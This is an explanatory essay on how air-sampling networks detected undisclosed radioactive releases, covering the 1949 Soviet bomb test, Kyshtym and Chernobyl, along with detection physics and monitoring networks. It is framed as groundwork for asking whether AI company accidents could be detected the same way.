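# How foreign monitors detected concealed radiological releases, and whether AI accidents could be detected the same way

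## Radioactive releases, traces and the networks that look for them

Laboratories in many countries sample the air for traces of artificial radioactivity. Since 1949 they have several times detected a nuclear event in a foreign country whose government had not announced it. The best-known case is the April 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, which became known after an alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106 crossed Europe, and no country acknowledged being the source. In 2019 an explosion near the Russian village of Nyonoksa released radioactivity, and officials said little about the cause. The Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, which fell on Canada in 1978 with a nuclear reactor on board, is a less clear-cut case. So is the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which was public knowledge, so independent measurements served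 mainly to check what officials said about it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence can also have accidents and may prefer not to announce them, which raises the question of whether outsiders could detect those accidents in a similar way.

A release here means radioactive material that escapes from a facility, vehicle or weapon into air, water or soil. The plume is the body of air that carries the material away.

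### Isotopes, half-lives and units

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but they can have different numbers of neutrons. These variants are called isotopes. Uranium-238, for instance, has three more neutrons than uranium-235. Many isotopes are unstable, which means that their nuclei eventually change into other nuclei and give off radiation. *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), a primer from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), calls such unstable atoms radionuclides.

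The half-life of a radioactive isotope is the time it takes for half of any large amount of it to decay. After *n* half-lives, (1/2)ⁿ of the original amount remains, so about a thousandth is left after ten. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and is practically gone after eighty. Anyone who finds it on an air filter therefore knows that a reactor, bomb or isotope producer made it within the past few weeks. Finding carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,730 years, does not show that it was made recently.

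The becquerel (Bq) is a unit of activity equal to one decay per second. Laboratories give the activity of air in becquerels per cubic metre or, for traces, in microbecquerels (µBq, millionths of a becquerel) per cubic metre. At 1 µBq per cubic metre, one atom decays in each cubic metre about every 11.5 days, according to *Measurement series of radionuclides in ground level air in Braunschweig*, from PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. The number of atoms present depends on the half-life, since activity equals the number of unstable atoms multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the half-life. At 1 µBq per cubic metre, each cubic metre contains on average one atom of iodine-131, or roughly 1,400 atoms of caesium-137, which has a half-life of thirty years.

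Becquerels describe the material, so a separate unit, the sievert (Sv), is used for the effect of radiation on a person. It expresses the dose, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs that receive it. The dose rate is the dose a person at a given place receives per hour. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Ionizing radiation and health effects* (2023) puts the threshold for acute radiation sickness at about 1 Sv. It also reports a significant increase in cancer above 100 millisieverts (mSv), with some evidence of an increase from 50 mSv in people who had CT scans as children. For comparison, *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, gives a worldwide average of about 3.0 mSv a year from natural sources, or about a third of a microsievert per hour.

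Monitors can measure amounts far below any of these levels. A detector can register the decay of a single atom, and a laboratory can draw a large volume of air through one filter to collect enough atoms to count. Each radionuclide also emits radiation at characteristic energies, so the laboratory can distinguish it from the natural radioactivity on the same filter. *Spurenmessung in der Umgebungsluft* (2026), a leaflet from the radiation protection association Fachverband für Strahlenschutz, lists a required detection limit of 0.3 µBq per cubic metre for caesium-137. Ordinary outdoor air contains about 5 Bq of natural radon per cubic metre, some 17 million times that limit.

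An amount that small adds a health risk that nobody could ever distinguish from the background. An adult breathes about 20 cubic metres of air a day, so a year of breathing air with 1 µBq per cubic metre adds up to less than a hundredth of a becquerel. The same adult, at 70 kilograms, already carries around 3,500 Bq of natural potassium-40, by PTB's figure of 50 Bq per kilogram. WHO treats the likelihood of long-term effects as proportional to dose, so the added risk is not strictly zero. A trace found abroad is therefore no sign of danger there, but it may be evidence of great danger near the source, where the plume was far more concentrated.

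### Why states built the networks

The United States and Britain used the first monitoring systems to gather intelligence on Soviet bomb tests, and the measurements became a public matter only later. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a European project in the history of science links that change to the controversy over fallout, the radioactive debris that settles after an explosion. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test at Bikini atoll spread fallout over inhabited islands and about a hundred Japanese fishing boats, and fishermen developed radiation sickness. The next year the United Nations set up a scientific committee, UNSCEAR, to collect data on radiation. According to UNEP, the committee's first report provided the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

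By then many governments were monitoring their own air, milk and rain. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *History of RadNet* dates the American Radiation Alert Network to 1956 and a separate milk network to 1960; their successor reached 140 air monitors in 2018. A network built for one purpose can also detect something else if it is kept running. Sweden built some 25 stations at the end of the 1950s to record gamma radiation from fallout on the ground. Jensen and Lindhe, of the Swedish radiation protection institute, reported in *Monitoring the fallout* that the stations had little to record except natural variation as the fallout faded, but proved very useful in 1986.

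The Ring of Five, an informal network of European laboratories, grew out of a similar change of use. IUR's *Overall context*, a history on the website of the International Union of Radioecology, begins with Swedish scientists who wanted to show that a complete ban on nuclear tests could be verified. China carried out the last atmospheric nuclear test in October 1980. As the debris thinned out over the next few years, weaker emissions that it had masked became easier to detect. From 1983, artificial radionuclides occasionally turned up in northern Europe without explanation. Sweden and West Germany began to search for the sources together, Finland, Norway and Denmark joined, and the laboratories agreed to telephone each other in a circle whenever one of them detected something unusual. The network answers to no government or international body. After Chernobyl it expanded to about twenty countries.

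Chernobyl also led the European Union to require its members to report airborne radioactivity. Germany harmonised its own measurements, which PTB says serve two protective purposes. They give early warning of an approaching plume, and they record normal levels against which to judge fresh contamination. The International Monitoring System (IMS), the newest of the large systems, is a worldwide set of stations for verifying the test-ban treaty that the United Nations adopted in 1996. It is designed to include 80 radionuclide stations. The host state operates each station, and the CTBTO in Vienna receives and analyses the data.

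### The Soviet bomb test of 1949

The method had its first major success before any of these public networks existed. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anyone was watching for a Soviet bomb test and learned that nobody was. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who worked at the naval laboratory that took up the problem, tell the story in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. That September Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detection. Weather planes began to carry filter papers on their regular routes over the northern Pacific, where air from the Soviet Union arrives.

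On 3 September 1949 one of these planes, a WB-29, flew from Misawa in Japan to Alaska. A filter paper exposed to the airstream for three hours at 18,000 feet gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. The alarm threshold was 50, according to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's internal journal. Until 1 August it had been 100, which this paper would not have reached, though a second paper from the same flight gave 153. This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records of the episode. The staff had little reason to think this alert was different, since American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

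They sent up more planes, which made 92 special flights between 3 and 16 September and collected over 500 radioactive samples. The British flew their own missions north of Scotland after a warning from Washington. Meanwhile, the naval laboratory extracted debris from rainwater at Kodiak in Alaska and in Washington. Fission produces different isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate, so an isotope ratio (the activity of one isotope divided by that of another in the same sample) can be used to date the fission. The laboratory concluded that the fission had probably taken place no earlier than 24 August. The US Weather Bureau traced the air masses backwards and arrived at 27 to 29 August. The explosion had taken place on 29 August at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

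The location was much less precise than the date. On 22 September the air force's chief wrote of an explosion "over the Asiatic land mass". He could attribute it to the Soviet Union without instruments, because no other country in Asia could have built a bomb. Chemists also separated plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater, and the plutonium's isotopic composition later ruled out a reactor accident.

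On 23 September, in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) told the public that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." but did not say how he knew. It is not entirely clear why he announced it then, though two accounts give reasons that may both be true. History News Network describes a decision to pre-empt Soviet triumphalism, while Northrup and Rock recall that people at a White House meeting were considering a few days' delay when they heard that a rumour was about to reach the newspapers.

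Burr, following the historian David Holloway, writes that Stalin and his colleagues did not know of the American detection system and had wanted secrecy so as not to spur the United States into building more weapons. The Soviet reply came through the official news agency, TASS, and the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reproduced it on 27 September 1949. TASS said that construction projects requiring "large-scale blasting work with the latest technical means" might have attracted attention abroad, and that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947, but it did not admit a test. Officials in Washington answered that their instruments would have detected any earlier explosion.

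### Forms of concealment

The Soviet government behaved in two different ways in those weeks, and the later cases add two more. At first it stayed silent, publishing nothing although it knew what had happened, as Soviet leaders also did in the first days after Chernobyl. Silence takes little effort and contains no claim that anyone could disprove, but it lasts only until somebody else speaks.

TASS replied with a partial or false account, acknowledging the explosions that foreigners had noticed but giving a harmless cause instead of the real one. Such an account can be harder to deal with than a flat denial because some of it is true.

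Denial means that a state rejects the event, or its own part in it, as Russia did over the ruthenium cloud of 2017. Other laboratories can test the denial against their measurements. Withholding data deprives outsiders of readings they would need for such a test. This becomes a serious problem when the accused state runs the sensors, as Russia did around Nyonoksa.

A release may go unannounced without being concealed, because the people responsible may not yet know they have had an accident. In 1998 a smelter in southern Spain melted a caesium-137 source along with ordinary scrap, and laboratories across half of Europe detected the trace. The governments that detect releases are not always open about their monitoring. According to the National Security Archive, the US Air Force did not acknowledge until 1975 that its Technical Applications Center ran the American detection system.

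### From release to disclosure

Every case in which a trace in the air revealed an event followed the same sequence of steps, and the process can stop at any step.

1. Material escapes. If a building or the ground holds it in, or if very little gets out, an accident can be grave for the people on the spot and invisible from abroad.

2. Air carries it. The wind may miss every station; after American tests in 1948, many of the naval laboratory's detectors barely registered the debris because they stood in the wrong places for the prevailing winds.

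3. A filter catches it. This takes a working station and a sample at the right time. In 1949 the next routine British flight was not due until 14 September, and that same month a Pentagon research board ordered a halt to further spending on the American programme, which its chairman then reversed.

4. A laboratory reads the isotopes. Old contamination can pass for new. Some American planes set off alarms because they had flown through debris at Eniwetok, a US test site in the Pacific, and at Braunschweig dry east winds still bring in dust with caesium from Chernobyl.

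5. Analysts infer a source. They compute a back-trajectory, the path a parcel of air took to the detector, and look for facilities along it. The step from a trace to a named facility or organisation is attribution, and it can go to the wrong address: in April 1986 Swedish suspicion fell first on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which lies much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl does.

6. Somebody confronts the responsible party. The aim is disclosure, a public statement of the accident by those who caused it. The accused can refuse, or answer as TASS did, and a government that has made the detection may decide to keep the knowledge to itself.

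## How trace radioactivity is collected far from its source

The basic method of passing air through a filter has changed little since an American plane carried a filter paper across the North Pacific in 1949. A pump on the ground now draws air through the filter for days, instead of a plane's airstream passing through it for hours. Most of the improvement has come from filtering more air and using better detectors to measure the radioactivity on the filter afterwards.

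### The sampler and the detector

A high-volume air sampler uses a powerful fan to draw air through a sheet of glass-fibre or plastic filter. Large models draw between 500 and 1,000 cubic metres an hour. Caesium, cobalt, ruthenium and most other elements of interest travel attached to fine dust, which sticks to the fibres. Gases pass through the filter, so xenon needs separate equipment. Part of the iodine also travels as vapour, so operators who want to collect all of it add a cartridge of activated charcoal.

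After some days an operator removes the filter, presses it into a compact disc and waits for its natural radioactivity to fall. A fresh filter is full of this radioactivity because it has also collected the solid decay products of radon. Those of radon-222, the most common isotope, disappear within hours. Lead-212, which comes from another radon isotope, has a half-life of 10.6 hours, so about a fifth of it is left after one day and less than 1 per cent after three. The drawback is that artificial isotopes decay too. In three days iodine-131 loses 23 per cent of its activity, and iodine-133, with a half-life of 21 hours, loses more than 90 per cent.

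The disc then goes onto a germanium detector inside a lead shield, which keeps out most of the radiation from the room. When a gamma ray (a high-energy photon from a nucleus) deposits its energy in the cooled germanium crystal, it frees electric charge in proportion to that energy. The electronics sort the resulting pulses of charge by size and build up a spectrum over many hours, in which each radionuclide has peaks at known energies. Caesium-137, for example, has its peak at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV). This technique is called gamma spectrometry.

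Germanium detectors can separate peaks about 2 keV apart, whereas the older sodium iodide crystals spread each peak over 40 keV or more. This resolution matters because some natural radioactivity remains however long the laboratory waits. The air at Klagenfurt in Austria contains 100 to 10,000 times as much beryllium-7, which cosmic rays produce, as caesium-137, according to *Origin of radioactivity*, a page from AGES, the Austrian agency for health and food safety. The beryllium peak lies at 478 keV, well clear of the caesium peak.

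Gamma spectrometry does not detect every radionuclide. Strontium-90 emits no useful gamma rays and plutonium emits only weak ones, so laboratories must separate both chemically to measure them. This can add days or weeks, and a laboratory may not attempt it without a reason for suspicion.

### A worked example

Suppose that the air contains 1 µBq of caesium-137 per cubic metre and that a sampler draws in 100,000 cubic metres, which takes a week at about 600 cubic metres an hour. If the filter retains all the particles, it ends up with

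10⁻⁶ Bq/m³ × 10⁵ m³ = 0.1 Bq.

That is one decay every ten seconds, from about 140 million caesium atoms with a combined mass of 0.03 picograms.

The detector registers only a small share of these decays. About 85 per cent of them produce the 662 keV gamma ray, a fraction known as the gamma yield. Assume that the detector records 4 per cent of those gamma rays in the peak, which is realistic for a compact disc placed directly on a good crystal, and that the laboratory counts for 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds. The expected result is

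0.1 × 0.85 × 0.04 × 86,400 ≈ 294 counts.

Whether 294 counts are enough depends on how many would have appeared in that part of the spectrum anyway. Suppose the background is 400 counts. Decay is random, so a background of that size typically fluctuates by its square root, or 20 counts. A common formula, which the American chemist Lloyd Currie published in 1968, gives the smallest signal that a laboratory will detect 95 per cent of the time if it accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of clean samples:

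L = 2.71 + 4.65 √B,

where B is the number of background counts. With B = 400, L comes to about 96 counts, which corresponds to 0.33 µBq per cubic metre. This is close to the limit of 0.3 µBq that the German leaflet lists for caesium-137.

Real detections often lie near such limits. AGES reports detecting iodine-131 in filters from Klagenfurt five times in 2025, at 0.4 to 0.7 µBq per cubic metre, just above the laboratory's detection limit. A single marginal peak is weak evidence, because a network that examined seventy clean filters a day with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would get three or four false alarms daily for every isotope it checked for. Analysts therefore look for a second peak from the same isotope, or for the same result at a second station.

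### Sensitivity and speed

A laboratory can get a result sooner by sampling less air, skipping the wait or counting for less time, but each of these raises the detection limit. The following figures use the same pump, detector and background rate as the example.

| Sampling | Waiting | Counting | Time from start to result | Detection limit for caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 24 hours | 11 days | 0.33 µBq/m³ |
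| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 3 days | 2.3 µBq/m³ |
| 3 hours | none | 1 hour | 4 hours | about 100 µBq/m³ |

The last figure is optimistic because a fresh filter would still hold radon decay products, which would make the background much higher. Even so, short samples make sense once a strong plume has arrived. In 1986, Sweden's defence research institute, FOA, normally changed its filters three times a week. According to *Chernobyl* (1986), a report from the Swedish radiation protection institute (SSI), FOA switched to samples of one to three hours on 28 April. It still identified around forty radionuclides on the early filters.

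The table also assumes that the contamination lasts for the whole sampling period, but plumes often pass sooner. If a plume with 14 µBq per cubic metre passes in twelve hours, a weekly filter will show an average of 1 µBq per cubic metre. Running the pump after the plume has passed collects no more caesium, so a longer sample is no more sensitive to a short plume, and it obscures when the plume arrived. Stations with different schedules will also report different concentrations for the same plume. Masson and colleagues (2019) had to estimate how long the plume had stayed at each place before they could compare measurements from across Europe in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*.

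Dose-rate stations avoid the delay. They measure gamma radiation from the air and ground, usually with a Geiger–Müller tube or similar counter. French stations take a reading every ten minutes, according to *Other Data Sources*, a page on the national monitoring network's site, mesure-radioactivite.fr. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, notes that the ordinary instruments cannot identify the radionuclides responsible.

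Dose-rate monitors also cannot detect traces. A cloud with 1 Bq of caesium-137 per cubic metre, a million times the concentration in the example, adds only about 0.1 nanosieverts per hour to a natural outdoor level of roughly 100. Ordinary variation in that level would hide the increase. A dose-rate network can therefore warn of a serious plume overhead or fallout on the ground, but it is of little use for discovering a distant release. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP)* (Sangiorgi, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2020) draws the same conclusion from Fukushima, because only the large air samplers could measure its debris in Europe. A few countries have added automatic probes that record a spectrum. These are much less sensitive than a high-volume sampler, but in a local emergency they can identify isotopes without laboratory analysis.

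### National networks and the European exchange

Governments own most of the equipment, and they have many more dose-rate stations than air samplers. Finland is typical, with nearly 260 automatic dose-rate stations (Virtanen, 2025) and eight sites where its radiation authority, STUK, samples air.

Finland's network of eight air samplers detected radioactive isotopes in January 2026. Filters that ran from 12 to 19 January contained manganese, cobalt and niobium at Imatra, only cobalt at Kuopio, and manganese, iron and cobalt at Rovaniemi, according to UNN's *Finland detects radioactive substances in the air but with no health threat*. Reuters' *Finland detects small amount of radioactivity, sees no health impact* reported that STUK announced the result on 30 January, eleven days after the sampling ended. Reactors produce these isotopes in normal operation, and maintenance work can release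 them. STUK ruled out the Finnish plants but named no other source, and said that in many cases nobody can identify one, according to Polsat News' *Alarm w unijnym kraju. W powietrzu wykryto substancje radioaktywne* (2026).

The dose-rate readings go to the European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP), run by the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy. EU members must take part, and other countries may join. Sangiorgi and colleagues report that 39 countries take part, with more than 5,500 automatic stations, most of which deliver readings within two hours of measurement. Far fewer countries share results from air samples. In February 2019, fourteen countries shared measurements of individual nuclides, and nine of them regularly sent air concentrations. Staff at most air-sampling stations still change the filters by hand once or twice a week, so the results may reach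 the platform more than a week late.

Anyone can view the dose rates on EURDEP's *Advanced Map*, which displays hourly averages for the previous 35 days. According to a presentation from NERIS, a European group for emergency preparedness, organisations that contribute data get full access to everyone else's, and Russia joined in 2003. The platform does not issue alerts; governments announce emergencies through a separate system, ECURIE. According to EURDEP, nobody has validated most of the readings on its map, and rain, snow or a faulty instrument can raise them. Rain does this by washing the decay products of natural radon out of the air, so a sudden peak usually has a harmless cause.

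### The Ring of Five

Members of the Ring of Five share odd results before anyone has explained them, which makes up for some of what the official exchange lacks. IUR says the group prefers new members whose stations can measure concentrations of one to tens of microbecquerels per cubic metre. Members first communicated by telephone, then by fax and later by e-mail, keeping the older methods as a backup.

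*The European Trace Survey Stations Network for Monitoring Airborne Radioactivity* (Masson, 2014) reports that the network had about 90 members by 2014 and had spread beyond Europe to Canada, the United States and Japan. It had a three-person board, but members could write to its mailing list without a minister's approval, which probably explains much of the network's speed. Masson adds that its laboratories were the first in Europe to detect the Fukushima plume. But outsiders have no right to see the messages, and the network cannot order anyone to take a sample. It is also inactive until a member notices something.

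### The International Monitoring System

The test-ban network combines several kinds of sensor. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified as meeting the technical specifications, and eight more were complete but uncertified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The table combines that report's station numbers with the share of expected data that certified stations delivered in 2024, from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

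| Sensor | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radionuclide stations (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |
| Noble-gas systems at those stations | 40 | 26 | 87.3% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |

A particle station works much like the sampler in the example, but on a daily cycle. It draws in at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour for 24 hours, the filter is set aside for up to a day, and a germanium detector then counts it for at least 20 hours. The spectrum is therefore complete about three days after sampling begins. The specification requires a detection limit of 10 to 30 µBq per cubic metre for barium-140, a fresh fission product. This is much less sensitive than the best weekly samplers, but daily sampling shows more precisely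 when a plume arrived.

The noble-gas systems extract xenon from the air. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out of an underground explosion or a damaged reactor even when the particles stay trapped. But medical isotope factories and ordinary nuclear power stations also release xenon all the time, which complicates detection. The CTBTO ran three transportable systems in Japan in 2025 to study this variable background.

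Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the ocean, and infrasound stations record pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear. These stations can time and roughly locate an explosion long before any debris reaches a filter, but they cannot show whether radioactive material escaped. They also do not detect a leak or a slow fire.

Stations send their data to Vienna in near real time, and the CTBTO passes the raw measurements and its analyses to all 187 states that have signed the treaty. The public does not have this access, but researchers can apply for contracts to use particular data. At the end of 2025, 28 contracts covered 60 users in 13 countries. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The network therefore runs provisionally, and no state can yet demand an on-site inspection.

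Some of the Russian-run stations stopped transmitting after the 2019 accident at Nyonoksa, but ordinary breakdowns are more common. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or might soon fail, including radionuclide stations in Canada, China, Japan and Russia.

### What the networks miss

Seventy-three radionuclide stations for the whole planet is one per 7 million square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Australia. National samplers give Europe much better coverage, but few other regions have anything comparable. A narrow plume can pass between stations, and a release in the middle of a large country may thin out or settle before it reaches a border. National siting policies also leave gaps. Sangiorgi and colleagues found that some countries spread their dose-rate stations evenly, while others cluster them around nuclear plants, along borders or near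 cities. Volunteers' Geiger counters, which became important in Japan after 2011, can fill local gaps but are no better than these stations at detecting traces.

Rain washes particles out of the air and onto the ground, often within a small area. This protects places further downwind but also removes particles that their samplers might have collected. In 1986, local showers left ground contamination in Sweden very uneven. According to SSI, the radiation level at Umeå rose tenfold, the largest increase in the national network of 25 gamma stations, while some stations showed no detectable change.

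A station can also record a plume without anyone noticing. Radiation began to rise at some of the Swedish gamma stations on Sunday, 27 April 1986, when nobody was checking them. The institute started to collect their data systematically only the next morning, after Forsmark had reported its alarm.

Monitors can also detect unusual radioactivity when there has been no new accident. In September 2024, the IMS station in Stockholm and several national networks found unusual amounts of caesium-137. A British team traced it to forest fires in the Chernobyl exclusion zone, which had lifted old fallout back into the air (*The source of anomalous caesium-137 detections across Europe in September 2024*, 2025). Such episodes take up analysts' time and give any government accused of a release a plausible alternative explanation.

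### Kyshtym, 1957

The largest accident that no foreign network made public happened on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals. It is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the plant's own town appeared on no map. A tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling system failed, releasing about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. Roughly nine-tenths of this fell close to the tank. The rest drifted north-east at a height of about a kilometre and contaminated a strip some 300 kilometres long. A newspaper in Chelyabinsk explained the glow in the sky as northern lights, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years.

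Several things made detection from abroad difficult. Kazakhstan was then part of the Soviet Union, so the nearest foreign border was well over 1,500 kilometres from Mayak, and the wind carried the plume towards Siberia, away from the laboratories of western Europe. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were all testing bombs that autumn. The waste consisted largely of cerium-144, zirconium-95 and strontium-90, which are also present in bomb fallout, so a foreign laboratory that collected a little of it would have had no obvious reason to suspect a source other than a bomb test. Laboratories also lacked germanium detectors, which did not yet exist.

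Better equipment would improve the odds of detecting an accident like the 1957 one today, though it is hard to say by how much. Common estimates put that explosion at 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT, well below the roughly 1,000 tonnes that the IMS infrasound network was designed to detect. But laboratories across Europe detected ruthenium in 2017 that probably came from the same region. With a different wind and less radioactivity already in the air, foreign monitors might have detected the 1957 accident too.

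Testimony eventually exposed the disaster. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976, apparently assuming that Western experts already knew. Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. Another émigré, the physicist Lev Tumerman, then described driving through an empty landscape in the Urals where road signs told motorists not to stop. Medvedev, and separately a group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reconstructed much of the accident from Soviet ecology papers on strontium in lakes and wildlife, which gave no source for the contamination. In 1977 the CIA released files showing that it had received reports of an accident many years earlier and had not published them. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion in 1989, nearly 32 years after it happened.

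## Chernobyl, 1986: from a Swedish gate monitor to a Soviet announcement

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 01:23 local time on Saturday, 26 April 1986 (23:23 on Friday in Sweden). Officials in Moscow heard of trouble at the plant in less than three hours, according to a Soviet safety official quoted in *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Moscow told the Soviet public and the rest of the world on Monday evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. By then Swedish scientists had concluded that a reactor had failed somewhere in the western Soviet Union. Times are Swedish unless noted; Moscow was two hours ahead of Sweden, and Finland was one hour ahead.

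### Sunday, 27 April

The plume reached the Baltic islands of Öland and Gotland at about six on Sunday morning, then moved over the mainland. Robert Finck, who then worked at the defence research institute FOA, reconstructs the first day in *Strålskyddsnytt* (2006), the magazine of the radiation protection institute SSI. At SSI's gamma station on the southern tip of Öland, the chart recorder's pen slowly began to climb. By evening the stations at Eksjö, Erken and Solna were also recording an increase.

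Nobody noticed because only three of the network's 25 stations were automated. The others recorded their readings on paper discs that somebody changed once a week, so SSI could get a current value only by telephoning for it. The Gotland station was not running at all, because staff had taken it down during a move and had not put it back. SSI was planning to close the whole network.

The charts might not have alarmed even an attentive reader. The Erken station measured 117 nanosieverts per hour on Sunday and 154 on Monday, an increase of about a third. Rain can cause a rise like that.

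Finnish instruments gave a much stronger signal. *The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities* (Sipponen, 1988) gives the readings in milliroentgens per hour, an older unit; 0.1 is about 1 microsievert per hour. At 15:50 Finnish time on Sunday, about sixteen hours before the first alarm at Forsmark, radiation at a research station exceeded the instrument's maximum of 0.02. The staff blamed a malfunction. At 20:40 a military station at Kajaani, in the north-east, measured between 0.07 and 0.1. The official warning limit was 0.07, five to ten times the normal level, and any agency that measured more had to inform the others.

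Kajaani reported its reading to the Defence Forces headquarters. But nearby stations showed no increase, and the headquarters took it for one of the random fluctuations that often occur in spring when the snow melts. The guess was wrong but reasonable, because single gauges do fail. That June, a gauge at the Finnish port of Kotka showed 1.8 milliroentgens per hour, more than four times the highest Finnish reading after Chernobyl. The authorities published the figure at once, before finding that it was most likely an instrument fault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Gauges Goofed*.

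At 07:00 Finnish time on Monday, an hour before anything happened at Forsmark, a station at Kuhmo, near Kajaani, measured 0.09. The headquarters passed the reading to the Finnish radiation authority, and the air force began taking air samples. It became clear only after midday that the readings were connected. The radiation authority issued its first bulletin at 16:00, more than two hours after the Swedes had announced their measurements.

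A civil servants' strike made all of this harder. It had closed some measuring stations, kept some of the radiation authority's staff at home and shut down a weather forecasting computer. Western newspapers gave a political explanation instead, that nobody in Finland dared to speak of radiation from the Soviet Union, but Sipponen calls this a misrepresentation. It cannot explain why people dismissed the readings on Sunday, when they blamed broken equipment or melting snow and had no reason to think of the Soviet Union. It might explain some of the later caution, since Sipponen himself describes agencies that avoided taking the lead in a politically delicate situation.

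### Monday morning at Forsmark

The Forsmark power station stands on the Baltic coast, about 150 kilometres north of Stockholm. Just after 07:00 on Monday, Clifford Robinson, a chemist at reactor 1, walked through a monitor that checks people for contamination as they leave the changing room. His shoes set it off. He assumed the monitor was faulty, since the shoes had never been inside the controlled area, but another monitor went off too. The monitors at reactor 2 also went off at about the same time. Anders Markgren, from the plant's information department, gave this account twenty years later in SSI's magazine.

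Other accounts differ on which way the staff were going. SSI's August 1986 report described employees who were leaving the plant and had crossed open ground between the buildings and the gate. A 2026 Kyiv Post article said they were arriving for work. The European Parliament's website, as quoted in Watching the Swedes' *How Sweden exposed the Chernobyl catastrophe* (2019), described an employee coming back from the toilet. According to Swedes in the States, Robinson told Radio Sweden that he had just had breakfast in the plant's coffee room, so he was already inside, which fits Markgren's version. But several monitors sounded for many people that morning, and staff going in both directions may well have set them off.

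The staff found nothing unusual inside the reactor buildings but elevated radiation levels outdoors. They still suspected their own plant, partly because reactor 3 had damaged fuel. A quick analysis showed that the material came from a reactor, not a bomb, so Forsmark could still be the source. At 09:30 the managers raised the alert level, and at around 10:00 they notified SSI. Local radio told listeners at 10:30 to stay indoors. At 11:00 everyone not needed to run the plant or deal with the emergency was ordered over the loudspeakers to leave, and about 800 people went to a decontamination station ten kilometres away. Some had to leave their shoes there and wear plastic covers home.

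The managers took the possibility of a leak seriously. According to a timeline from Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, they prepared to shut the reactors down and had an oil-fired power station on the west coast readied to replace the electricity. They did not cancel these preparations until 14:50 (the timeline's times are two hours ahead of Swedish time). Lars Wahlström, the head of radiation protection, recalled that his people had even gone inside the chimney to check it.

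Wahlström also telephoned the research centre at Studsvik, about 200 kilometres down the coast. Its management was in its own crisis meeting because it thought the material came from one of its laboratories. Each site could plausibly suspect a local source from its own measurements alone. SSI had convened its emergency group at 10:30 and heard from Studsvik shortly afterwards, so it was the first to have both reports. During the afternoon, the other three Swedish nuclear power stations also found increases, and laboratories in Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had as well.

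### FOA's analysis

FOA, which operated Sweden's air samplers for detecting nuclear tests, heard about Forsmark at 12:15. By chance, it had a fresh sample. That morning Ingemar Vintersved had collected the filter that had been running in Stockholm over the weekend and left it in the laboratory to let the decay products of radon fade. When he heard the news on the radio, he immediately put the filter on the gamma spectrometer, and within a minute he could see more fission products than he had ever seen before.

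The filter contained caesium-134, which forms in reactors but hardly at all in nuclear explosions. That ruled out a bomb, and according to SSI several isotope ratios led to the same conclusion. Analysts had also estimated that the contamination on the ground at Forsmark came from a reactor release between 10 and 48 hours old. The reactor had exploded some 56 hours before the first alarm, so the estimate was too low, but it was close enough to show that the accident had happened during the weekend.

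FOA ruled out the Swedish reactors using air back-trajectories, which the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute (SMHI) sent it automatically every morning. That Monday's trajectories for Stockholm came from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, and did not pass over any Swedish plant. FOA listed five Soviet sites where the accident could have happened: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. It reported this to SSI at about 13:00, three-quarters of an hour after it first heard of the alarm.

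It is less certain how far the trajectories narrowed the search. Twenty years later, Finck remembered them as pointing to Estonia and Latvia, but none of the five sites is in either country. Christer Persson, a meteorologist at SMHI, told the Kyiv Post that he had run a research model on his own initiative and traced the air to the south-western Soviet Union. He could not reach SSI by telephone, so he eventually faxed the result without telling his superiors. SSI's list of five sites is probably the most reliable of these accounts because it dates from three months after the event. The list includes Chernobyl but does not single it out.

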